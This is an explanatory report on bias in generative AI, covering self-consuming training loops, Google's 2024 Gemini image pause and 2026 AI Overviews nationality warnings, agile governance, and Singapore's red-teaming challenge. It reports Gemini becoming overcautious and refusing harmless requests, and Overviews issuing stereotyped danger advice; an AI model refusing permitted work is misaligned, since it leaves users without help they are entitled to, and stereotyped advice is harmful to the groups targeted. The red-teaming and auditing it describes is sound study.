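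The toy model explains only part of this. The software wrote every article without random sampling, which is a strong form of sharpening. But the human articles were balanced, and the toy formula leaves a balanced set unchanged. The lean came from GPT-2 itself, which had written 46.8% right-leaning and 47.9% centrist articles before this training. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing tendencies. In its own experiments, language features changed less regularly, and some rose and then fell.

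The later GPT-2 figures are also less reliable than the early ones, because the classifier was trained on articles by journalists and much of the generated text was incoherent by the tenth round.

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a better comparison. They also reduced the share of left-leaning articles in each round to simulate users leaving a service that suits them badly. After three rounds of training on generated text, the share of right-leaning output had risen from 55.9% to 71.4%. When the model was trained on real articles in the same changing mix, the share rose only to 59.8%. The changing mix accounts for about 4 points of the rise and the generated text for roughly 12.

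Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the newest direct test for gender bias, reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on five rounds of generated ones. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. The bias score is based on the squared differences in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. It was 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies, and the table gives the score after five generated rounds.

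| How the model wrote the biographies | Each round continued from the last model | Each round restarted from an earlier copy |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the opening of a real one | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| Imitating three real examples | 13.5 | 18.9 |

In the top left condition, the model's errors grew in line with stereotypes. It increasingly favoured women when identifying nurses and men when identifying professors. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the effect, but it did so only in the first row. In the second row, the score was much higher with restarts.

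The low score of 13.5 is not good news either, because a smaller gap between groups can mean that a model has become worse for everyone. The score had reached 18.8 in the second round and fell as the model deteriorated. By the fifth round, the model's accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Wang, Cai and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where the gap between easy and hard questions shrank during repeated training. Keeping older data preserved more of both the models' ability and the gap.

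Proskurina and colleagues also argue that bias rises before quality falls, and that ordinary quality checks would therefore miss it. The first round supports this, since the score in the top left condition rose to 15.8 while MMLU accuracy barely changed. But the large increase came only in round four, when MMLU accuracy had already fallen from 42% to 34%. Scores also rose and fell by 3 or 4 points between rounds, so small differences in the table mean little.

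### Image models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) report the most extreme result in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They trained a chain of image generators, each on pictures from the one before, and a chain of classifiers that took their labels from earlier classifiers. On a set of celebrity photographs, with groups defined by gender, the minority group's share of the pictures fell to 0% within ten rounds.

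Results differed on other datasets. On FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race and gender, image quality deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. On coloured handwritten digits, the generators ended up drawing shapes like an 8. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which category will take over. The conditions were also harsh, because the main experiments used only data generated by the immediately preceding models.

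In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested how bias changes as generated images replace real ones from the web in training data. They replaced between 0% and 100% of about 2.8 million captioned web images with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions, then trained a version of CLIP on each mixture. As the generated share rose, the gap in image-search accuracy widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed the same between skin tones. Half of their results had no clear direction. They also tested captioning models, where a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one model but was 2.2 at both the lowest and highest generated shares in another.

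Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original images were already very skewed, so similarly skewed replacements changed little. In a second dataset, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people nine to one. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have hidden gender and age from the models trained on them. They warn against relying on this blurring, since newer generators may produce clearer faces.

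Chen and colleagues' use of the original captions as prompts probably also affected their results, because Seshadri and colleagues found very little bias amplification when they prompted with training captions. The generator in this experiment may therefore have amplified bias only a little. People who type "an engineer" and post the result online would add more heavily skewed pictures. Chen and colleagues also ran only one round of generation and training, and the models they trained recognise or describe pictures instead of generating them.

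*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) tested image classifiers over several rounds of training on generated data and found that the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator. The evidence for a steady rise in bias is therefore stronger for language models than for image models, though most of the language experiments concern political slant and none used a model with more than eight billion parameters.

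Commercial image models have not followed the pattern in the toy model's all-generated column. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the newest version of Stable Diffusion drew a smaller share of men than the earlier ones. This is only weak evidence against a feedback loop, because the developers changed the design and the data between versions, and other improvements could have masked a rise in that share caused by generated pictures.

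### Filtering and other remedies

People rarely publish everything a model produces. In the toy model, suppose the generator does not sharpen at all, but users post its pictures of male engineers 1.5 times as often as those of female engineers. The posted share of men is then 69%, the same as with sharpening. Filtering can also offset sharpening. If the generator sharpens 60% to 69%, and the developer keeps all the pictures of women but only two in three pictures of men, the share returns to 60% and the loop stops.

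Wang, Cai and colleagues used this kind of selection for text. Their system writes several continuations of each article and keeps the one that scores best for quality and for matching the political leaning of the original. It also collects more examples from the disadvantaged group. They report that this reduced the growth in bias. Wyllie and colleagues balanced their training batches by choosing from a pool 25% larger than they needed. This preserved more of the minority group in the celebrity pictures, but the groups' shares remained unequal. It worked poorly for race on FairFace, because the generator had produced too few adequate pictures of non-white people.

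Deleting stereotyped examples is less dependable. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemma 2 2B write new instructions from old ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They started from sets with low, medium and high bias.

| Starting set | Bias without a remedy | After filtering | After adding gender-swapped copies |
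|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 0.424 | 0.241 | 0.005 |
| Medium bias | 0.140 | 0.278 | 0.009 |
| High bias | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.039 |

The swapped copies, such as "male nurse" beside "female nurse", scored far better than filtering. But the score measures how strongly a simple classifier leans towards one gender when given the instructions, so a set with equal numbers of each gender would score well almost automatically. It doesn't measure whether a language model trained on such a set would write fairer stories.

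Another measure used by Kattamuri and colleagues rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the low-bias set and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in the high-bias set when no remedy was applied. They infer that the model pulls any starting set towards its own level of bias. Both changes are in the direction this would predict, though the two sets were still far apart after three rounds. Similarly, in the toy model with half human data, a training set that began with 90% men would fall to 75% and settle there.

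Keeping human data in the training set is the remedy with the most support. When Wang, Wu and colleagues mixed 10% of the real articles into every round, the right-leaning share after ten rounds was 41.9%, below the first model's 53.7%. Keeping all earlier training data gave 42.7%. Training for longer, so that each model memorised its data, helped only in the early rounds and made the text worse.

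The same remedy, keeping 10% of the real articles, failed when all the human articles came from centrist outlets. Centrist output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this amplification, which is accurate relative to the first model, but the output was still less skewed than the human articles, which were all centrist.

A model trained on human data tends to reproduce whatever those data contain. A developer could avoid generated material by using an archive from before 2022, when image generators reached the public, but the model would then learn that period's portrayals of men and women at work.

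## Google's corrections after public complaints in 2024 and 2026

Developers can balance and filter training data before release, but they also correct products already in use, often after users post examples of bad output. Google did this in two prominent cases. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot generated images of historical figures with implausible ethnic variety, and in August 2026, its search engine gave different advice about being alone with a man depending on the man's nationality.

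### Gemini's pictures of historical figures

Google introduced image generation in Gemini at the beginning of February 2024. Within three weeks, users of X were sharing its pictures of America's Founding Fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the people in them were almost exclusively Black, Asian, Indigenous or otherwise non-white, and conservative commentators treated this as proof of a "woke" agenda at Google. (The pictures later played a part in the American order on political bias in federal AI.)

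On Wednesday 21 February 2024, Google posted on X that drawing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but was "missing the mark here" (AllSides, *Google pauses Gemini AI image generator after it created inaccurate historical pictures*, 2024). On Thursday it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. On Friday it apologised and acknowledged that the tool sometimes produced a diverse range of people even where this made no sense (AP, *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*). The following week, Google's chief executive called the episode "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, 2024).

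Biometric Update's *Unforeseen algorithm problems give Google a Gemini migraine* summarises two faults that Google named. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would be clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended, so it misclassified harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people in late August 2024, six months after the pause. It used a newer image model, Imagen 3, and at first offered the feature only to paying subscribers writing in English.

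### How rewriting a request can cause this

Google attributed the fault to tuning but didn't specify where in the system it lay. Hidden rewriting of requests, which is common in commercial systems, could produce such pictures. Suppose a company finds that its image model draws nearly every doctor as a white man. It has a language model add a randomly chosen ethnicity to any request for people that doesn't state one, before the request reaches the image model. "A doctor" then becomes "a South Asian doctor", as intended. But "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't state an ethnicity either, so the image model might be told to draw "a Black German soldier in 1943". If the language model chose for each picture among five ethnic groups, including white, with equal probability, a set of four pictures would show only white soldiers about once in 625 requests.

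Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If one request in 100 is for a historical scene of this kind, the instruction may suit the other 99, and test requests for doctors, engineers and cleaners would reveal no problem. At that rate, a service that handled a million requests would still return 10,000 false results.

The company could add an exception for historical scenes, but the language model would then have to infer who could have been present. That is easy for the Founding Fathers but harder for Roman soldiers, because the Roman army recruited in North Africa and the Middle East as well as in Europe. An image of a legion with only pale-skinned soldiers would therefore also be inaccurate.

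The same fault can arise without rewriting prompts, if a company trains the image model towards variety. Changing a trained model takes longer than editing an instruction, which a company can do in an afternoon. The six-month gap suggests that Google did more than edit an instruction, though it may also have been waiting for the political attention to fade. Urman and colleagues found that Google still used prompt rewriting in the later Imagen 4.

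The former European parliamentarian Schaake, in *Gemini AI controversy highlights AI racial bias challenge*, asked whether technology companies should decide what representation looks like. The German soldiers are an easy case because hardly anyone disputes what the picture should have shown. People do disagree about how a chief executive should be depicted, and a hidden instruction sets the baseline without the user knowing there was a choice.

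### When a correction creates a new bias

The Gemini pictures are the best-known example of over-correction, in which a fix for bias produces a new error. Language models may also over-correct, in a less visible way. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes seven experiments that Fulgu and Capraro reported in 2024. In three of them, the researchers gave OpenAI's models short sentences in a child's style, on subjects such as a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. They gave each model 40 sentences, repeating each one ten times.

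The score below is 0 if a model always chose the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always chose the opposite one. A non-binary writer counts as 0.5.

| Model | Sentences with feminine cues | Sentences with masculine cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

The models gave the doll to a girl nearly every time, but they often gave the Superman figure to a girl too. GPT-3.5 attributed one sentence about football to a girl in all ten attempts. With the two kinds of sentence weighted equally, girls made up about 74% of GPT-3.5's imagined writers and 61% of GPT-4o's. A model that followed every stereotype or chose at random would have produced 50%.

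Fulgu and Capraro suspect that tuning for inclusivity caused the imbalance. Their experiments did not test this, because they compared finished models without including copies from before the tuning. The models could also have learned the pattern from their training text, since many people find a girl with a Superman figure less surprising than a boy with a doll. When asked why it had attributed a sentence about drawing a boy to a female writer, GPT-3.5 mentioned diversity in five of nine replies, but a model's explanation of its own answer is poor evidence of the cause. The imbalance shrank with each newer model, as the models attributed more of the masculine sentences to boys.

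The other experiments are harder to explain as inheritance. GPT-4 rated its agreement that violent acts would be acceptable in moral dilemmas, such as preventing a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7. Abusing a woman scored 1 in all 20 runs, while abusing a man averaged 4.20. Torture showed little difference, at 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man. GPT-4 therefore accepted torturing a woman far more readily than abusing her, although it ranked torture as the worse violation when the question left out gender. A general concern for women's safety would not produce this order, but a correction tied to particular words could, if the tuning had covered many examples of abuse against women and few of torture. Fulgu and Capraro could not check this because they had no access to the tuning data.

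Image studies suggest that over-correction can be temporary. Hammad and Sowah found that DALL-E 3 drew mostly female chief executives, whereas Gupta and Brown found that OpenAI's later GPT-image-1 drew mostly men. The studies looked at different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but a company that checked only for too many women after the first result could have missed a return to too many men.

A correction that pushes output in one direction is likely to overshoot unless someone sets a target and checks for errors in both directions. The checks also need to include requests that the correction should not affect. If Google's testers had tried both "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943" and required variety only for the doctor, the 2024 fault would have been obvious.

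### Advice about being alone with a man

The second episode concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Signs of trouble had appeared in June 2026, when *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described Overviews that replied to phrases as if in conversation. One user had apparently searched for "you mean a lot to me" and felt that the answer was flirting.

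Press accounts differ on when users noticed the advice on nationality. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, dates the public's tests from 23 August, when the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video about it, but dates Google's admission to 20 August. The admission came before the video because English-speaking users had already complained. A Reddit user had noticed the pattern, and on 20 August Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reproduced it for "an African" and "an Indian". The Italian fact-checking site Facta traces the first examples in English and French to the middle of the month, according to Capoccia (2026), in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*. The French video drew a second, larger wave of attention after Google had said it was working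 on the fault.

In the video, the comedian searched in French for "I'm alone with an Italian". *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) quotes the answer, which recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to one's intuition. When the search named an Algerian instead, the answer's second sentence already gave the numbers for contacting the police or sending an emergency text. Someone who followed such advice could send the police to an innocent man, so the possible harm goes beyond how Algerians are portrayed.

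Google agreed on X that the results were wrong, but maintained that answers varied with the exact search and did not single out any one group. Some evidence supports this. Hajdari reports that a search about a Haitian returned a reminder that nationality makes no difference. Mitra (2026), a researcher on search systems, explains in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* that results almost certainly depend on the user, the place and the time, and that Google may also draw answers at random from the model's probabilities. However, answers that vary in this way can still be biased. If a warning appeared in half of all searches about Algerians and a tenth of those about Italians, the two groups would still be treated unequally.

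Two French technology sites tested whether the problem extended beyond Overviews. *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* (Imperatrice, 2026), published by Numerama, repeated the experiment with several models and origins to find out where the bias came from. For Next, Saliou tested the Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities in the test than about several African ones. All three also presented Roma as dangerous.

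Hajdari notes that Gemini was the only one of the three that gave advice in response to the bare statement. The others needed a direct question. "I'm alone with an Algerian" doesn't make clear what the person wants, so a system that answers has to guess, and *BanglaBBQ* found that models rely on stereotypes when they guess. The problem in August therefore seems to have come from both an association between some nationalities and danger, which all three companies' models had to some degree, and a search engine that had begun to reply to fragments of speech.

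### What Google's fix changed

In *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, Fraga (2026) reported a correction to Google's AI search on 24 August. A HuffPost test cited by Hajdari found that, by 26 August, the same prompts led to general remarks or a request for more context.

Asking for context is a sensible alternative to guessing what an ambiguous phrase means. But a woman who is in danger may type exactly these words, and she now has to explain herself before she sees an emergency number. Showing the number for every nationality would have been just as fair, and safer for her.

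The correction was also incomplete. Capoccia reports that Facta tried about 45 nationalities in Italian on 26 and 27 August, after Google said it had solved the problem. Five still produced an identical warning, with the emergency number and a helpline for victims of violence and stalking. In October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported the same kind of contrast in Russian. Life.ru receives some of its funding from the Russian government and has some reason to embarrass an American company, but its examples resemble the earlier ones. The table compares these results with those from before the fix.

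| Test | Date | Language | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | about 20 August | English | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Video described by Saliou | 23 August | French | Algerian | Italian |
| Capoccia | 26–27 August | Italian | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian; Christian; white | Indian, Chinese, German, Israeli; Muslim; Black |
| Life.ru | by 2 October | Russian | Avar (a people of the Caucasus) | Belarusian |

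The results for religion look like over-correction. In Mitra's searches, the warning appeared for a Muslim but not for a Christian, while a week later Facta found the reverse. Google may have suppressed the warning for the words that drew complaints and left it in place for "Christian" and "white", which had drawn fewer. But Mitra and Facta searched in different languages, and nobody recorded what the Italian searches returned before the fix. Some X users had also replied to the accusations of racism by posting examples of the warning appearing for white people and Christians in English and French, so the correction may not have caused those warnings.

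The evidence on nationality is clearer. The most widely shared complaint in France concerned Algerians, and the same search in Italian still produced a warning days later. A fix that removed the underlying association would have worked in Italian too. When Facta reversed the sexes and searched as a man alone with a woman, the warning disappeared for every nationality except Albanian. This suggests that the system treated the original phrase as a possible case of violence against women and used nationality to estimate how likely that was.

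A language gap is also consistent with other research. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) tested models on debate-style prompts and found that they linked Arabs with terrorism and religion at least 95% of the time despite their safety training. Biases grew sharply in languages with less training material, which the study attributes to safety training done mainly in English. Italian and Russian have plenty of material, so this finding can explain only part of what Facta and Life.ru saw.

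A deeper fix would require changing the model, but developers do not yet have a reliable way to remove stereotypes from it. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) linked the Google episode to *StereoTales*, in which instructions to avoid stereotypes removed only a small part of them. The article described such bias as harder to assess, explain and control than it appears.

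### Complaints as a feedback loop

Ordinary users found the fault in both episodes, and TechCentral reports that Google thanked users for their feedback in its 2024 apology. Google responded quickly. In 2024 the pause came a day after Google's first statement and about three weeks after the feature's release. In 2026 the answers had changed within six days of the admission, although Overviews had been replying to stray phrases for at least two months by then.

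However, complaints are a poor guide to which faults matter most. A screenshot could show either of these faults without explanation, and people with large audiences shared them. Saliou found that three companies' chatbots treated Roma as dangerous, but the viral posts were about other groups. ChatGPT and Claude leaned in a similar way to Gemini but drew much less attention, probably because they didn't answer the bare phrase that people were copying.

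In 2024 Google withdrew all pictures of people, which stopped the historically false ones but also left users without pictures of doctors or families for six months. In 2026 it kept Overviews online, and users still got some of the bad answers. Withdrawing a feature is safer when a company doesn't know how far a fault extends, but it is much easier to do with a new chatbot feature than with a search engine used by billions of people.

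Outsiders could judge individual results in both cases, but they had no good way to verify a repair. During the 2024 pause they had nothing to test, and they could not see any hidden instructions before or after it. In 2026 anyone could repeat the search, but because answers vary between attempts, a partial fix can look complete. If a warning still appeared in three searches out of ten, a person who searched once would have a 70% chance of missing it. Ten searches would reduce that chance to about 3%, but only for one nationality in one language. Google could determine whether the fix was complete by counting warnings in its own logs, and could publish the rates by nationality. Organised outside audits could partly check the fix by repeating searches.

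Public authorities played little part in these corrections. The sharpest official reaction in 2024 was to a text answer rather than the pictures. Arab News' *'Fascist Modi' response by Google's Gemini AI sparks diplomatic row* reports that India's junior technology minister accused Google of breaking the law with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. At the start of March, the Indian government told companies to seek permission before releasing under-tested AI models, but dropped the requirement two weeks later. Writing in 2026, Hajdari cites the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency for its research on discrimination against Roma, but reports no action by any regulator against Google. Facta's journalists chose to check the repair within days, and no one outside Google was required to repeat the test in the other languages.

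## The case for agile governance over fixed rules

In 2024 and 2026, Google decided for itself when to act on complaints, what to fix and when the fixes were complete. Supporters of agile governance want a regulator to run that process in public. Their case developed from older disputes about technologies such as nuclear power.

### From Collingridge to generative AI

Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers on technology policy often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with his answer to it. By the time a technology's harms are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His answer was that societies should choose technologies whose mistakes they can correct cheaply, keep alternatives available, move in small steps and keep looking for errors as long as a technology is in use. He did not think better forecasting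 would solve the problem. His case studies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

Generative AI fits this description only in part. Large models need a great deal of capital and specialised data centres, but developers can easily change the hidden instructions that rewrite users' requests. By Collingridge's standard, a regulator can experiment with rules about these instructions but should be more careful about what it allows developers to build into the model.

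Technology changes faster than the law, a gap legal scholars call the "pacing problem". As a result, some rules become obsolete, and some new problems have no rule. The World Economic Forum proposed a remedy borrowed from software development, where teams release a product early and improve it in short cycles. Its *Agile Governance* (2018) defined the approach as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable" policymaking that involves businesses and civil society as well as governments. A follow-up guide, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), urged governments to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn".

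Governments adopted much of this in October 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) advises governments to assess regulations repeatedly, involve the public early, focus rules on outcomes and allow supervised experiments. It also required a report within five years on whether it was still relevant. The OECD's policy paper *Agile mechanisms for responsible technology development* describes agile governance as a way to build flexibility into traditional governance, which implies that the two can work together.

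The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) applies the idea to systems that produce text and images. It describes one option, "complex adaptive regulations", which respond to their own effects. These need defined goals, measures of success and thresholds for changing the rules. Zhao, writing about China, calls an ethics-oriented form of agile governance the best model for generative AI, but adds that it still has to move from theory to practice.

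### What the evidence supports

The argument for agile governance of bias starts from the fact that models change faster than statutes. OpenAI went from launching ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, to releasing GPT-5 in less than three years, while the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. This difference in speed proves less than supporters of agile governance often suggest. It is a good reason to let a regulator set technical details, such as a named test or a numerical limit, because these go out of date. But it is a poor reason to have no statute, since a ban on treating people worse because of their nationality still applies when Google replaces a model.

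Supporters also point out that bias varies by language, use and model version. The language differences in *StereoTales* and Google's incomplete fix in Italian are strong evidence of this. People in different countries also worry about different biases. When experts prepared for a testing exercise in Singapore, the Indian group listed caste among its main concerns, the South Korean group listed physical appearance, and the Thai group put national identity first. Lawmakers could hardly list every such stereotype in advance.

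The third claim is that no single measure captures bias. The earlier example of 20 women in 100 pictures of chief executives supports this, since whether the pictures counted as biased depended on the baseline. So do models that do well on BBQ but write stereotyped stories. However, this is also a problem for agile governance, because a regulator can only learn from results it can measure. With five measures to choose from, it could nearly always find one that had improved, so it would need to state beforehand which one it will use to judge the results.

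Supporters conclude from these claims that rules should set goals and change as evidence comes in. That follows only if someone collects the evidence regularly and someone with power acts on it. A statute could meet both conditions by setting a permanent duty, requiring annual audits and letting a regulator update the test. The three claims support making tests and thresholds revisable, but not making the duty itself voluntary.

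### One cycle for an image generator

Suppose an American regulator wants to deal with an image generator that draws too few women at work. The table shows one full cycle, with invented rules and results.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Goal | The regulator decides that pictures of ordinary jobs should not mislead people about who does them. |
| Measure | It compares women's share of the pictures with their share of the US workforce in each of 20 jobs. |
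| Threshold | A gap of more than 15 percentage points in any job counts as a failure. |
| Test | An outside laboratory generates 400 pictures per job, using several wordings. |
| Report | The company publishes the results for all 20 jobs. |
| Correction | The company chooses how to fix the failures. |
| Retest | The laboratory repeats the test with new pictures and adds requests that the fix should not affect. |
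| Revision | The regulator changes any part of the rule that did not work. |

The goal's wording, "who does them", already sets the workforce as the baseline, whereas "who can do them" would suggest equal shares. The regulator should make this choice openly because everything afterwards depends on it.

In the first test, 48 of the 400 pictures of chief executives show women. That is 12%, which is 21 points below the 33% of real American chief executives who are women. The margin of error with 400 pictures is about 3 points, so the company has clearly failed. The same result from only 20 pictures would be inconclusive, because the margin would be about 14 points.

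Testing 20 jobs also creates a risk of false alarms. If an acceptable system had a 5% chance of failing the test for each job through bad luck, and the results were independent, it would fail at least one about 64% of the time. The laboratory can reduce that risk to about 5% by counting a failure only if it recurs with a fresh set of pictures.

The company then adds an instruction to vary people's gender when a request doesn't specify it. In the retest, women make up 30% of the chief executives, which is well within the limit. But the laboratory has also asked for pictures of the signing of the US Declaration of Independence, and some of the signers are now women. The company has to narrow the instruction and be retested again before it passes.

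The last stage distinguishes agile governance from ordinary product testing. Real figures from *Stable Bias* illustrate a flaw in the 15-point threshold. In the fifth of occupations with the fewest women, women hold 7.5% of the jobs, but only 1.4% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into clusters associated with women. The gap is about 6 points, so DALL-E 2 would pass. A system that never drew a woman would pass for every occupation where women hold less than 15% of the jobs. The regulator could add a requirement that women's share of the pictures be at least half their share of the jobs. DALL-E 2 would then fail, while Stable Diffusion 2, at 5.3%, would pass. A careful drafter might have noticed this flaw at the start. If nobody had, and the threshold were in a statute, the flaw would remain until the legislature found time to amend it.

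In *Data and AI governance*, Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay (2025) propose a similar process within a company. Developers score a language model for bias before release and retrain it if its score falls below a threshold. Once the model is in use, software checks each answer, holds back those that fail and prompts the model again with extra instructions. Checking answers one at a time could catch an insulting one but not a skew across many acceptable ones, which is why the regulator's cycle tests whole sets of pictures.

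### Objections and replies

A company that spends a year building a model wants to know which rules will apply when the model is finished. If the permitted gap could shrink from 15 points to 10 before then, the company might have to repeat expensive work. The World Economic Forum itself warns about threats to legal certainty, though it is discussing laws that overlap. The regulator can answer much of this objection by fixing the procedure for changing the rules. It could announce each new threshold a year ahead and apply it only to models released after it takes effect. The rules would then adapt more slowly, which loses some of the benefit of agile governance. Fixed rules aren't always clearer, either. A company can learn little from a statutory duty to take "appropriate measures" against bias until a regulator or court has interpreted it.

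Capture by industry is harder to prevent. The companies that sell these systems know the most about them and can afford to attend every review, while a small charity may manage only one. Businesses have also helped write the case for agile governance. Two of the three lead authors on the World Economic Forum's 2024 paper came from the consultancy Accenture, and the contributors included staff from Google, Microsoft and Meta, alongside academics and campaign groups. An article in the European Business Review cited an Accenture survey in which executives said they felt a duty to write policies for new digital industries. Desjardins, at George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, read the OECD's text as a call to quickly reduce obstacles to innovation.

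Genus and Stirling describe a similar concern of Collingridge's, that technical experts tend to serve the large organisations that commission their work. They also recall the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted opposing interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A regulator could apply a weaker version by paying independent testers, publishing their data and giving the groups shown in the pictures a formal vote on the measures. But Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, and a veto for everyone could stop the rules from changing. Companies can also capture fixed rules while lawmakers are drafting them. Agile governance gives companies more opportunities to do this, but also gives their opponents more chances to reverse the result.

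A related worry is that officials who keep revising a rule will not be held accountable for it. The OECD concedes that flexibility may lead to more discretion and more case-by-case trade-offs. It recommends evidence, public involvement and close monitoring as safeguards, and the World Economic Forum adds that agility should not weaken oversight or the separation of powers. A legislature could set the goal and the limits of the regulator's power, require published reasons for every change and let courts review them. These measures do not give a person who lost a job because of a biased system a right to enforce, so protection against allocative harm should be written into statute.

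The OECD also recommends non-binding approaches only where somebody can properly monitor the outcomes, a condition that supporters of voluntary guidelines tend to overlook. Outsiders with access to an image generator can count who appears in its pictures, but they cannot see what millions of users asked for and received unless the company shares its records. By this standard, purely voluntary rules are hard to justify for a company that keeps its records secret. According to MLex (2025), the OECD later warned that relying on codes of practice and self-regulation for AI could harm more heavily regulated fields that use it, such as synthetic biology. It recommended more agile oversight instead, which shows that it distinguishes agile governance from self-regulation.

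Measures can also become less useful once companies know them. A developer could correct bias for the 20 jobs in the test and leave hundreds of others alone. The laboratory can keep some jobs secret and replace them each year, but if every job changes, nobody can tell whether a better score reflects a better system or an easier test. A sensible compromise is to keep half the jobs the same for comparison and rotate the rest. The regulator should also run the old measure alongside any new one for at least one cycle. Fixed rules are more vulnerable to this kind of gaming, because companies have longer to adapt to a test that doesn't change.

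Finally, people may suffer harm while the regulator learns. A service that makes 100,000 pictures of workers a day would produce 36.5 million during a one-year cycle. A skewed set of pictures probably does little damage in a few months, and the company can change later ones, but advice that leads someone to call the police on an innocent man may do damage that no later correction can undo. A regulator can therefore set binding minimum rules for known serious harms from the start, with power to order an immediate halt, and keep the slower cycle for questions such as the right share of women in pictures of scientists. Harm also continues while a legislature debates fixed rules.

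### Naming companies in public

The best evidence that feedback can change a product predates generative AI. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were highest for women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' products and added two from Amazon and Kairos.

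All three of the original companies released updates within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. But Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

The comparison suggests that publicity made a difference, because the companies that had not been publicly named still lagged behind even though software in general was improving, but it isn't conclusive. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first audit, so their progress over the same period is unknown. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so companies that knew about the collection could have improved more on those faces than on others.

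No government ordered these corrections, so the result supports public audits, which a fixed law could require as easily as an agile one. The auditors also knew the gender of the people in the photographs, so each classification had a right answer. A company cannot easily defend software that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women, but if its image generator draws few female chief executives, it can dispute what the right share would be.

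### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore has tried to gather evidence on biases that Western tests overlook. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming exercise, in which people deliberately look for faults in a system. The IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries in November 2024 to test four language models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

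Participants had to write as ordinary users would and submit any answer they considered biased. Trained reviewers then accepted or rejected each one.

| Part of the challenge | Answers submitted | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

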